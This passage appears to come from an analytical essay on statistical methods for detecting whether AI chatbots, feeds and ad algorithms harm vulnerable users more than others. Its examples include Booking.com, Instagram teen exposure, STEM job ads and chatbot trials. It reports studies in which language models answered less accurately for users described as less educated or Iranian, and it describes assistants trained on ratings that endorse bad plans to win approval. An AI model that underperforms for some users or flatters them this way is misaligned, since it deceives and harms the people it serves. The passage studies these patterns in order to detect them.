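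They tested this on an experiment in which the travel website Booking.com had offered a free benefit to a random half of 37 million browsing sessions. The company already had a model that predicted the benefit's effect on bookings. Averaged by country, its predictions varied much less than the effects measured in the experiment. Among the smallest countries, the estimated bias ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the country effects. For the five largest, which supplied over three-quarters of the sessions, it stayed within one standard deviation. Some of the spread among small countries must be noise in the experimental estimates, although the company excluded countries with fewer than 10,000 sessions to limit this.

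This matters for claims about vulnerable people, who are often a small minority. If a product harms them badly and most users not at all, a model that pulls everyone's estimated effect towards the average will understate the harm to them. Persson and colleagues test for this bias by subtracting the effect measured directly in the group from the average of the model's predictions for it, and checking whether the difference is large compared with its standard error. Their correction removes only part of the estimated bias, because in a small group the estimate may be mostly noise. If the true bias equals its standard error, the best fraction to remove is a half.

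The correct way to average ratios within a group is to weight each one by its starting rate. Suppose that training raises the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 4% for half of a group's messages, and the rate stays at 20% for the other half. The group's overall rate rises from 10.5% to 12%, a ratio of 1.14. The unweighted average of the two ratios is 2.5, which wrongly suggests that harmful replies have more than doubled.

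### The arithmetic of rare groups

If a system raises the risk of some harm by 10 percentage points among 2% of its users and doesn't affect anyone else, the average risk rises by only 0.2 points. Even a large trial could easily miss an increase that small.

Bai and colleagues give the variance of a difference in means as the variance of outcomes among treated people divided by their number, plus the same quantity for untreated people. In a balanced trial of N people, where outcomes have variance σ² throughout, this comes to 4σ²/N. For a group that makes up a share s of the sample, it is 4σ²/(sN), and for everyone else it is 4σ²/((1 − s)N). The variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum of these:

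4σ²/N × 1/(s(1 − s))

With s = 0.02, the last factor is 1/(0.02 × 0.98), or about 51. Detecting a difference between the 2% and everyone else therefore takes about 51 times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% significance level, if about 10% of people suffer the harm anyway (σ² = 0.09).

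| What the trial has to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 10 points | 283 |
| An average effect of 0.2 points | 706,000 |
| A 10-point difference between 2% of users and the rest | 14,400 |
| The same difference, when half the sample comes from the 2% | 1,130 |

A researcher who knows which group to examine can detect the harm with about one-fiftieth of the people needed to detect it in the average effect. Recruiting a larger share of participants from the rare group reduces this number further, but only if the researcher can identify its members beforehand. Testing many groups requires larger samples to allow for false alarms.

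A group's rarity is much less of a problem for paired tests and for comparisons of a model before and after training, because the auditor can send as many messages from the 2% as from anyone else. These methods can therefore detect targeting that a trial with human volunteers would be too small to find.

### Recording vulnerability too late

If an investigator measures vulnerability after people have used the system, random harm can look as if it fell on the vulnerable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and the system makes 5% of them and 5% of the other users depressed. On a questionnaire given afterwards, the original 100 score as vulnerable, and so do the 45 others whom the system made depressed. The investigator would find harm in 50 of these 145 people, or 34%, and in none of the remaining 855.

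Something similar can happen without a questionnaire. After a tragedy, relatives and lawyers search a person's past for signs of fragility and may find some that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

### Labels that are often wrong

Even a measure taken at the right time can put people in the wrong group. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of the 2% of users who are vulnerable, but also labels 5% of other users as vulnerable. Only about a quarter of the people it labels as vulnerable would be. A 10-point difference in harm would then look like a difference of 2.4 points, and detecting it would take about 79,000 people instead of 14,400. An investigator who finds no difference may therefore have missed a real one because the labels were poor.

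Errors in scoring harm can create a difference between groups as well as hide one. If a language model judging the replies wrongly flags 8% of harmless answers to distressed users but only 2% of those to others, a paired test will show a 6-point difference for a system that treats everybody alike. Comparing the system before and after training removes this false difference, provided the judge makes the same errors both times. Those errors can change if training makes the replies warmer and the judge wrongly flags warmth as manipulation. People could check for this by scoring a sample of replies from each group and each version without being told which group or version a reply came from.

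### Invented users

Paired tests can overstate a difference between groups because they usually rely on descriptions that a researcher or a language model wrote, and real users may seldom disclose so much. If announcing loneliness raises the rate of harmful replies by 20 percentage points, but only 5% of lonely people mention it, the announcement raises the average rate for lonely people by one point. Paired tests can also understate the difference, because lonely people may reveal their loneliness by when they write or by returning to the same subject every evening, and an auditor who varies only an explicit statement would miss those cues.

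An auditor could start from messages donated by real users and change one detail in each. Counting the messages that contain the detail would also show how common it is. However, donors may not be typical users, and the most vulnerable users may be the least willing to donate.

### Platform tests that show each version to different people

Companies and researchers often compare two versions of something with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. On advertising platforms, this assignment decides only which ad a user is eligible to see. The delivery algorithm then selects which eligible users see it, and may select different kinds of people for each ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery.

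In 2018, Braun and Schwartz tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram and found that different ads reached different mixes of men and women. The ads targeted everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall, on the American side of the border. Women made up 52.2% of the users who saw ads featuring a domestic violence officer, but 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer. Braun and Schwartz could detect this difference only because the platform reported results by gender. Algorithms also use a lot of information that advertisers never see, so balance on gender and age wouldn't prove that the audiences were alike.

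Divergent delivery can even reverse a result. In an earlier draft, Braun and Schwartz (2021), in *The A/B Test Deception*, describe cases where every type of user responds better to ad A but the overall figures favour B. Suppose a regulator uses a platform's tool to compare a plain gambling ad with a pushy one:

| | Problem gamblers who deposit money | Others who deposit money | Share of viewers who are problem gamblers | All viewers who deposit money |
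|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ad | 15% | 1% | 60% | 9.4% |
| Pushy ad | 20% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |

The pushy ad draws more money from both kinds of people, but it looks safer because the algorithm showed it mostly to people who rarely gamble. Adding a control group for each ad gives a sound estimate of that ad's effect on its own viewers, but comparing the ads is still misleading because their viewers differ.

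Burtch and colleagues measured divergent delivery in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. They found that 22% of the differences between the two versions' audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.16% in the Lift tests. They describe the divergence as intentional, because an advertiser who will run the winning ad through the same algorithm wants to know how the ad and the algorithm perform together. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) likewise says the problem lies in presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments.

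Researchers disagree about whether careful settings can prevent divergent delivery. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when both versions had the same objectives, target audiences, budgets, bidding and placement. They checked the numbers that Meta uses to rank ads, which partly answers Braun and Schwartz's concern about hidden features. But only three of the 181,890 tests met these conditions, and a search over two years found only 17 more. Burtch and colleagues don't claim that the settings remove divergent delivery completely. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time.

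Someone studying the delivery algorithm itself wants to measure the imbalance. If a platform randomly assigns users to be eligible for either a scam or an ordinary ad, and the scam reaches far more people who have clicked on scams before than the ordinary ad does, the algorithm has treated those people differently. The same data would not reliably show which ad does more harm to a given person.

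## Equal behaviour that harms some users more

An assistant that treats every group of users alike can still do most of its harm to one group, because some people are more susceptible than others. Suppose that people who take epilepsy drugs and people who take hay fever tablets each ask an assistant once whether they can stop, and it wrongly encourages 5% of each group. Stopping the epilepsy drugs may cause a seizure, while stopping the hay fever tablets may cause a week of sneezing. If the bad advice harms 40% of the epilepsy patients who receive it and 5% of the hay fever patients who do, then 2% of all the epilepsy patients and 0.25% of all the hay fever patients come to harm. The rate of harm is eight times as high among the epilepsy patients, although the assistant didn't target anyone.

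An auditor can distinguish susceptibility from targeting by counting the harmful replies each group receives. If both groups were equally susceptible, an eightfold difference in harm would require an eightfold difference in the rate of harmful replies, such as 5% against 0.6%. Scoring about 300 replies to each group would usually be enough to distinguish this from equal rates. The auditor should take the replies from real conversations, since the groups may ask different things.

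To measure susceptibility directly, a researcher would have to give both groups the same replies and compare the effects. This would be unethical with dangerous medical advice, but a researcher could show both groups the same harmless false claim, ask a week later who still believed it, and then correct it.

### Different starting rates

Training can also give a system the same incentive for a harmful behaviour with two groups of users and still change the behaviour more with one of them. For example, both groups might have a reward gap of +1, but before training the assistant might agree with 2% of bad plans from one group and 10% from the other. The second group may ask about subjects on which the model is less reliable.

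At β = 1, training multiplies both groups' odds of agreement by 2.718, as the log-odds rule predicts. The rates rise to 5.3% and 23.2%. Which group training affected more depends on how we measure the change:

| Scale | Group starting at 2% | Group starting at 10% | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +3.3 | +13.2 | Second group |
| Ratio of new rate to old | 2.6 | 2.3 | First group |
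| Shift in log-odds | +1 | +1 | Neither |

Percentage points show how much more bad advice each group receives, so a regulator deciding whom to protect should use them. An investigator trying to infer the objective should instead use log-odds, which track the reward gap. The second group's larger rise in percentage points matters to its members, but it is not evidence that the objective gave a higher reward for agreeing with them.

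To rule out this explanation, the investigator needs the rates from before training. The ratio between the groups' rates fell from 5 to 4.4 during training, but someone who tested only the trained assistant would find rates of 5.3% and 23.2% and might conclude that training had singled out the second group. The comparison also needs a lot of data, because log-odds are hard to estimate for rare behaviour. With 1,000 replies per group from each version, the difference between the two shifts would have a standard error of about 0.3, so the investigator couldn't reliably tell equal reward gaps from gaps of 1 and 1.5.

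### Patients who start at higher risk

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) call effect heterogeneity "fundamentally a scale dependent concept" in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, their guidance on analysing clinical trials. Even if a treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, as the diabetes prevention programme roughly did, patients at higher risk gain more in absolute terms. Kent and colleagues consider the absolute difference most important for treatment decisions, because a small benefit may not outweigh the side effects.

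One example is RITA-3, a trial of invasive treatment for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply. Patients in the highest-risk eighth had bad outcomes about eight times as often as those in the lowest-risk quarter. The treatment did more good than harm for high-risk patients, but low-risk patients did not benefit. Its relative effect also varied, so starting risk only partly explains this difference.

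The same is true of a harmful product. If a chatbot raised everybody's risk of a depressive episode by a fifth, a starting risk of 20% would rise to 24%, and a starting risk of 2% would rise to 2.4%. The higher-risk group would suffer ten times as many additional episodes per person.

Kent and colleagues recommend an analysis that could detect this. The researcher first predicts each person's risk without the treatment from many characteristics together, then estimates the treatment's effect among people with similar predicted risks. In a randomised trial of a chatbot, depression might increase more among teenagers than among adults overall, but by the same amount among teenagers and adults who started at the same risk. Starting risk would then account for the difference between the age groups. According to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, most trial reports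 still compare patients on one characteristic at a time. Such comparisons reveal especially little about someone who is young, lonely and already depressed.

### Unequal exposure and unequal susceptibility

Social epidemiology, the study of how social conditions affect health, has names for these routes to unequal harm. *Differential vulnerability and susceptibility* (Diderichsen, Hallqvist and Whitehead, 2018) separates differential exposure, where one group has more contact with a cause of disease, from differential susceptibility, where the same contact harms one group more. It reserves "differential vulnerability" for a broader idea that also includes people's capacity to respond, such as the means to avoid a danger or recover from it.

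Alcohol is their main example. In many countries, poorer people die more often from alcohol-related conditions, even though heavy drinking is more common among richer people. A Danish study compared men who had more than 28 drinks a week with men who had 14 or fewer. Heavy drinking was associated with 577 additional cases of alcohol-related disease per 100,000 person-years among well-educated men, and 866 among men with little education. The heavier-drinking group had no upper limit, so the less-educated men in it may have drunk more than the well-educated men, but the difference in disease is too large to dismiss.

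For a chatbot, exposure here means the number of harmful replies a person receives. If lonely people receive three times as many harmful replies as others, the auditor should divide each group's total by the number of messages it sends. If the rate per message is the same for both groups, the difference comes entirely from how much they use the chatbot. Harm also depends on a person's capacity to respond. Two teenagers may receive the same advice and believe it equally, but only one has a parent who notices and takes them to a doctor.

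It may be impossible to say how much each cause contributes to the difference in harm. Diderichsen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which heart disease develops in 1,000 of every 100,000 poor people and 500 of every 100,000 rich people. More of the poor people smoke, and smoking also adds more to their risk. Reducing their smoking to the level of the rich would narrow the difference by 171 cases, and removing their extra susceptibility would narrow it by 113. Doing both would narrow it by only 217, because 68 cases depend on both causes together and are counted in both figures.

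The overlap grows when groups differ greatly in both exposure and susceptibility. Suppose each member of one group receives ten harmful replies a year and is harmed by 4% of them, while each member of another receives two and is harmed by 1%. Reducing the first group's replies to two would remove 84% of the difference in harm, and reducing its susceptibility to 1% would remove 79%. In court, an expert for the company could truthfully say that most of the difference would disappear if the first group were only as susceptible as the second, and an expert for the plaintiffs could truthfully say the same about exposure.

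### Heavy users who are easily affected

Exposure and susceptibility may often go together. Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, propose that the same characteristics lead people to choose certain media and make those media affect them more. These include temperament, mood, stage of development, and family and friends. For instance, aggressive people may seek out violent films and respond to them more strongly. If lonely people use a chatbot three times as much as others and each bad reply harms them three times as much, the total harm to them will be nine times as great.

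According to Valkenburg and Peter, the evidence that temperament and similar traits affect media use is strong, but the evidence that they change how people respond to media is weaker. Studies of adolescents have since tried to measure how much responses vary from person to person.

*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 63 Dutch adolescents about their mood and social media use six times a day for a week. On average, their moods were no better or worse after passive use, such as reading other people's posts, but 46% tended to feel better after it, 10% tended to feel worse and 44% showed little or no difference. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) followed 479 adolescents for 100 days and found that 60% experienced negative effects on all three outcomes measured: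 well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. The proportion of people social media seems to harm therefore depends heavily on what researchers measure and for how long.

These differences may not be due to susceptibility, because the adolescents didn't all see the same things. Beyens and colleagues found that the relationship between mood and time spent passively on Instagram varied from person to person, but they found no such variation for WhatsApp. Instagram chooses what to show each user, whereas WhatsApp mostly delivers messages from people they know, so differences in content could explain some of the variation, though a study of 63 people can only suggest this. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record what each person saw as well as how they felt.

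Susceptibility may also change within months. *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) followed 297 adolescents through two three-week studies, six months apart. Each study ranked the adolescents by how social media seemed to affect them, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.05 to 0.25. Susceptibility may be more stable than these figures suggest, because the first COVID-19 lockdown in the Netherlands fell between the studies and estimates for single individuals are noisy. Still, an auditor who identifies the most susceptible users shouldn't assume that the same people will be the most susceptible six months later.

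### Trials of chatbots

Experiments with chatbots often report encouraging averages. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which a companion designed for wellness improved college students' well-being relative to that of students who weren't assigned it. Such averages could conceal harm to a minority. According to other research summarised in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), heavy, emotionally dependent use of chatbots can make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support.

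For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. Among people who were equally lonely at the start, those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end, as were those who avoided their own emotions. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

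Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these results may not reflect susceptibility to chatbots. People who become strongly attached to others may grow lonelier over any four weeks, with or without ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and say that establishing causes would require controlled experiments.

Comparing the randomly assigned versions is more informative. Among people who were already highly dependent on the chatbot, those with the engaging voice ended the trial less dependent than those who used text. This is the opposite of what we would expect if emotional design mainly exploited dependent people. However, the researchers first measured dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so the version each person received could already have affected who counted as dependent.

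Even a single version may have treated users differently. In text conversations, ChatGPT's messages contained about as much self-disclosure as the participants' own, which Fang and colleagues suggest may reflect mirroring. If people with strong attachment tendencies disclosed more, they may have received different replies. The researchers had already used automated classifiers to label replies that ignored a user's boundaries or failed to offer support. Comparing how often participants with strong and weak attachment tendencies received such replies would help show whether susceptibility or the chatbot's behaviour was responsible for the greater harm to some users.

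*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has a better design for measuring effects by type of user. It randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play a game, and followed them for three weeks. Because the researchers measured loneliness at the start, they could compare equally lonely people in the two groups and estimate the exposure effect at each level of loneliness. But Replika might reply differently to lonely people, so a larger effect on them could reflect susceptibility, targeting or both.

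### When susceptible users supply most of the reward

Someone who believes that optimisation caused the harm can reply that equal treatment doesn't rule this out. If a few susceptible users supply most of the reward, optimisation may produce a system that treats everyone in the way that earns reward from those few.

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of a chatbot by average daily use. A tenth of its users are highly susceptible and use the current version for 60 minutes a day, while the others use it for 5. A more possessive version, which complains when people leave, raises use to 75 minutes among the susceptible users and lowers it to 4 among the others. Average use rises from 10.5 to 11.1 minutes, so the company gives everyone the possessive version, even though 90% of users spend less time with it.

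Training on ratings can have the same result if the assistant has no cue to tell the groups apart. The expected reward gap then depends on each group's share of the ratings, which may be very different from its share of users. Suppose susceptible users are 10% of users but give 60% of the ratings, and their reward gap is +2 while everyone else's is −1. The expected gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or +0.8. If each user counted equally, it would be −0.7, and training would make harmful replies less common.

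With a starting rate of 5% and β = 1, training raises the rate of harmful replies to 10.5% for everyone. If harm follows 40% of these replies in the susceptible group and 5% in the other, as in the example of prescribed medicines, the results are:

| | Harmful replies | Susceptible users harmed | Other users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 0.25% |
| After training | 10.5% | 4.2% | 0.52% |

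This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem, because the covariance between harmful replies and reward can be the same for every prompt.

It is less certain that susceptible people supply most of the reward. Valkenburg and Peter's proposal gives some reason to expect it, since heavy users have more opportunities to give ratings and contribute more of the time spent. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day, against an overall average of 5. The trial also linked heavy use to loneliness, but that doesn't show that heavy users were more susceptible. Harm can also reduce reward, because someone hospitalised after following bad advice may never open the app again.

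A company could test this explanation with its own records by recalculating the expected reward gap with each user counted once. If the gap changes from positive to negative, as in the example, the training favoured harmful replies only because some users gave many more ratings than others. Comparing the assistant before and after training should also show that harmful replies became more common for every group, including people who consistently rated them down.

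Even if this reply is correct, it weakens the argument from concentrated harm, because the argument loses its second step, that training shifts behaviour most with the users who suffer most. Susceptible users suffered eight times as much harm as others before training, and the ratio would have stayed the same if training had halved the rate of harmful replies. The evidence that training did damage is the rise in that rate from 5% to 10.5%, which an investigator could detect without knowing who was harmed.

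## Unequal behaviour that this objective did not cause

A system may send one group more harmful output per message than another for reasons unrelated to the suspected objective. Users may look for the harmful material, advertisers may find some people cheaper to reach, or the system may have treated the group badly before the system was optimised. An investigator can often distinguish these causes from optimisation, but rarely by the size of the difference alone.

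### Teenagers who see more posts about bodies

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed a sample of what those teenagers had seen over three months. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, which carries a Reuters report on the internal study, 223 of them often felt bad. "Eating disorder adjacent" posts, such as those judging body types or about disordered eating, made up 10.5% of what these 223 saw, compared with 3.3% for the others.

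Ranking by engagement would produce this pattern if unhappy teenagers click on such posts more often. Jenny Radesky, a professor of paediatrics who read the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. Meta's researchers were more cautious, writing that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings" and that unhappy teenagers might be seeking the posts out.

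The posts may also have caused the unhappiness, because Meta grouped teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram. Measuring body dissatisfaction before the three months began would have helped to rule this out.

Provocative material in general, including posts about risky behaviour and suffering, also made up more of what the vulnerable group saw, at 27% compared with 13.6% for the others. Even if these totals include the posts about bodies, the shares without them are 16.5% and 10.3%. An interest in dieting doesn't explain that difference, although an unhappy teenager might look for posts about suffering too. Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the posts that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. This helps to explain why the posts stayed on Instagram, but not why some teenagers saw three times as many as others.

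### When ranking learns from demand

It is hard to separate what teenagers want from what the ranking does, because the ranking learns from their clicks. Suppose a feed starts by showing every teenager 3.3% body-focused posts. Each week, it multiplies the odds of showing such a post by the teenager's click rate on these posts divided by her click rate on others. If she clicks on them 10% more often than on other posts, they will make up 10.5% of her feed after 13 weeks, while a teenager who clicks on both equally often will still see 3.3%.

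By then, about 11% of the first teenager's clicks will go to body-focused posts, so the feed will seem to match her taste. If the feed had not changed, the figure would have been 3.6%. The investigator should therefore compare how often she clicks on each kind of post when she sees it. That rate stays only 10% higher for body-focused posts than for other posts throughout.

In this example, her taste creates the reward gap, and the ranking turns a slight preference into a threefold difference in exposure. She could have wanted the posts and still have seen so many because of optimisation for clicks. Demand is a rival explanation only for the posts she would have seen without that optimisation, such as those she searched for.

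An investigator could therefore count separately the posts that reached each teenager through searches, followed accounts and recommendations. If demand alone were responsible, the difference between the groups should come mostly from searches and followed accounts. Radesky doubts that it does, because much of what people see comes from the feed. Followed accounts are ambiguous, however, because a teenager may have discovered them through a recommendation.

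Test accounts avoid the problem of real users' histories. Fortune (2026) describes researchers who created teen accounts on Instagram and received recommendations that included self-harm and body-image content. Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative". If the findings are right, Instagram recommends such posts even to accounts that no unhappy teenager uses, but this doesn't explain why unhappy teenagers see more of these posts than others do. To study this difference, researchers could create pairs of accounts with identical histories, make one account in each pair click slightly more often on body-focused posts, and measure how quickly the two feeds diverge.

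The 2026 trials of Meta produced clearer evidence about what the company wanted than about how its ranking affected different teenagers. In February, plaintiffs' lawyers confronted Mark Zuckerberg with internal documents on his efforts to increase the time that children and teenagers spent on Instagram and Facebook (Dinzeo, 2026, *Zuckerberg confronted with Meta files on teen use in social-media trial*). In a federal trial in Oakland in August, the states presented internal documents that they said showed teenagers were more likely than adults to see harmful content (MLex, 2026). Lawyers there also presented a 2021 survey in which 8.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had seen content about self-harm within a single week (The Next Web, *‘The young ones are the best ones’*).

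The documents about time spent are better evidence of an objective than any pattern of harm could be. The exposure figures could still reflect demand, because teenagers may look for different things from adults. The features at issue in another trial don't rule out that explanation either. According to The Business Times' *Meta disregarded its own research on teen harm, Tennessee tells jury*, the state's lawyers argued that Meta designed autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll to keep teenagers on Instagram as long as possible. Meta's lawyer replied that the company studies such problems in order to fix them. Infinite scroll could increase the number of harmful posts a teenager sees, but raising their share from 3.3% to 10.5% would also require something to select those posts.

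### When some people's attention costs more

The price of reaching people also affects who sees an ad. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) worked with a small website that advertised careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) on Facebook. The website ran the same ad in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women. Facebook displayed it 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women.

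Women clicked on 0.167% of displays and men on 0.131%, so lower click rates among women cannot explain why an algorithm that maximised clicks would favour men. Lambrecht and Tucker also found no sign that women used Facebook less. The gap in displays between men and women was no larger in countries where fewer women work or go to school, although the researchers counted the many countries without data as scoring low.

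They conclude that other advertisers pay more to reach women, especially younger women, because women make many household purchases. Ad auctions weight each bid by the predicted chance of a click, and the website initially bid up to 20 cents per click. At the click rates above, that bid is worth about 26 cents per thousand displays to men and 33 cents per thousand to women. If a shop bids 20 cents per thousand for men and 40 cents for women, the careers ad will win the auctions for men and lose those for women, even though women are more likely to click on it.

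Slides on the study by Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) provide some support for their explanation. Suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women, but the website paid nearly the same price per click for both sexes, about 9 cents. The similar prices are less of a problem for the explanation than they seem, because an advertiser with a low bid limit loses the expensive auctions and pays only for the ones it wins.

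The click rates are a bigger problem, because the women who saw the ad may have been more likely to click than women in general. If women's attention costs more, the ad will win an auction for a woman only when she seems unusually likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click on the ad, and men and women gave similar answers. But nobody assigned the ad to users at random, so we can't be sure how women who didn't see it would have responded.

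The same imbalance appeared on Google, Instagram and Twitter. It was by far the largest on Instagram, with six times as many displays to men as to women, but men there also clicked more than twice as often as women. Optimisation for clicks may therefore explain more of the difference on Instagram than on Facebook.

Price can't fully explain unequal ad delivery in every case. *STEM and teens* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with an ad targeted at high schools. Girls received 24 fewer impressions than boys on average, although reaching either sex cost the same.

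### A platform's own predictions

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues measured the effects of price and content separately. To isolate the effect of price, they ran identical Facebook ads with daily budgets between $1 and $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. Price alone can therefore change an ad's audience, as Lambrecht and Tucker supposed.

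They then kept the budget, timing and target audience the same and changed only the ad. A bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men, and a cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. The two ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so price couldn't explain the difference. The audiences also differed from the start, before users had much chance to respond.

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was classifying ad images automatically by making stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still read the picture. When the researchers targeted all adult users in the United States, ads with hidden masculine pictures reached an audience of about 60% men, and those with hidden feminine pictures about 45%. Since the ads looked the same, users' reactions could not have caused the difference. The most likely cause is Facebook's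 prediction of who would find each picture relevant.

Job ads had similarly uneven audiences. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. For these ads, the evidence supports optimisation for predicted response, rather than price, as the main cause of the differences in audience.

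A platform could reply that it was sending each job ad to the people best qualified for it. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this by pairing jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, whereas more than half of Instacart's were women. The researchers ran ads for both jobs on Facebook and LinkedIn, at the same time and with the same target audience. On Facebook, the audience that saw the Domino's ad had a larger proportion of men than the audience that saw the Instacart ad, but the researchers found no significant difference on LinkedIn.

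Qualifications can't explain Facebook's result, but a difference in interest might. Women may be more likely to click on an ad for Instacart, in which case Facebook's algorithm predicted correctly. Or the algorithm may have learned from past data that women work there and predicted from this that they would click. Showing both ads to a random sample of men and women, and comparing their clicks with the predictions, would help to show which explanation is right.

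Ad prices can also concentrate harmful ads on vulnerable people. If few advertisers want to reach poor people, showing them ads costs less, so a payday lender with a small budget may reach mostly poor people. An investigator could run the lender's ad alongside a harmless one with the same budget, timing and target audience. Price should skew both audiences in the same way. If only the lender's ad reaches mostly poor people, the investigator should check whether predicted clicks are the cause. The same explanation would be likely if scam ads were shown mostly to people who had clicked on scams before.

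### Worse answers for less educated users

Chatbots can also treat groups differently because of what they learned before training on ratings. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short descriptions of users in front of multiple-choice questions and measured whether three language models answered less accurately. In one experiment, the descriptions came in pairs that gave the user the same country and hobbies but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly:

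| Description of the user | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the highly educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the highly educated one. GPT-4 scored about the same for all of them. Llama did worse with every description than with none, and did better for the less educated American than for the highly educated one. Adding any description at all seems to have caused the drop. Someone who compared only the less educated users with the version with no description would have mistaken this drop for discrimination.

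Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two main causes. One is prejudice in the models' training text, since native English speakers often underestimate the intelligence of people who speak English as a second language. The other is training on people's ratings. People who know little about a subject may give high ratings to answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, so a model may learn to give such answers to anyone who seems uneducated.

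If approval were the main cause, accuracy should fall most on questions where many people believe the wrong answer. Compared with giving no user description, describing the user as a less educated Iranian lowered Claude's accuracy by 12 points on 817 questions about common misconceptions, but by 26 points on the science questions, where users probably have fewer mistaken beliefs to confirm. Approval therefore seems a poor explanation of Claude's behaviour. It is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4 and Llama, which in another experiment did worse for less educated users mainly on misconception questions designed to make models answer wrongly.

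Some of Claude's replies suggest that it was imitating the user instead. It answered a question about charts correctly but in broken English, and told another user that its own schooling had "mostly focused on more practical things". In pretraining text, descriptions of people like these users may often be followed by text in their voice. If so, the difference in behaviour would already have existed in the base policy.

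Comparing the model before and after training on ratings would test whether that training caused the unequal behaviour. If the log-odds of a wrong answer differed between the groups by the same amount before the training, the training didn't create the difference. Outsiders can make this comparison for Llama 3, because Meta released an earlier version of it, but not for GPT-4 or Claude Opus.

These effects may differ in size in current models, since all three models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The descriptions were also mostly invented and rather crude, such as one in which a Russian villager explains that he speaks English "but not fancy, yes?"

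### Mistakes in both directions

A system may also fail a group because it is worse at the task for them. This doesn't explain Claude's results, because every version of a question had the same wording and Claude gave other users the right answer. But in ordinary use people write their own questions, and a model that misunderstands unusual grammar or a regional expression will make more mistakes with people who write that way.

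The direction of the mistakes can help to identify the cause. Suppose an assistant endorses 20% of the bad plans that one group describes, compared with 5% for everyone else. If it misunderstands the group's messages, it should also reject more of their good plans. If it has learned to win their approval by agreeing, it should reject fewer. An investigator who tests only bad plans can't tell the two apart:

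| | Bad plans endorsed | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 5% | 5% |
| Group the assistant misunderstands | 20% | 20% |
| Group the assistant tries to please | 20% | 1% |

The investigator could also rewrite the group's messages in standard English without changing their meaning. If the assistant had trouble understanding the originals, it should now make fewer mistakes. But it should also make fewer mistakes if it had learned to recognise people who like agreement by their unusual grammar, because rewriting removes that cue. This test therefore can't replace the one with good plans.

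Capability can also vary with what people pay. Suppose a company gives free users a small model that endorses 12% of bad plans and paying users a larger one that endorses 4%. If 90% of teenagers and half of adults use the free version, the models will endorse 11.2% of teenagers' bad plans and 8% of adults', although neither model responds to age. Comparing teenagers and adults who use the same model would remove the difference.

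### Safety training that protects people unevenly

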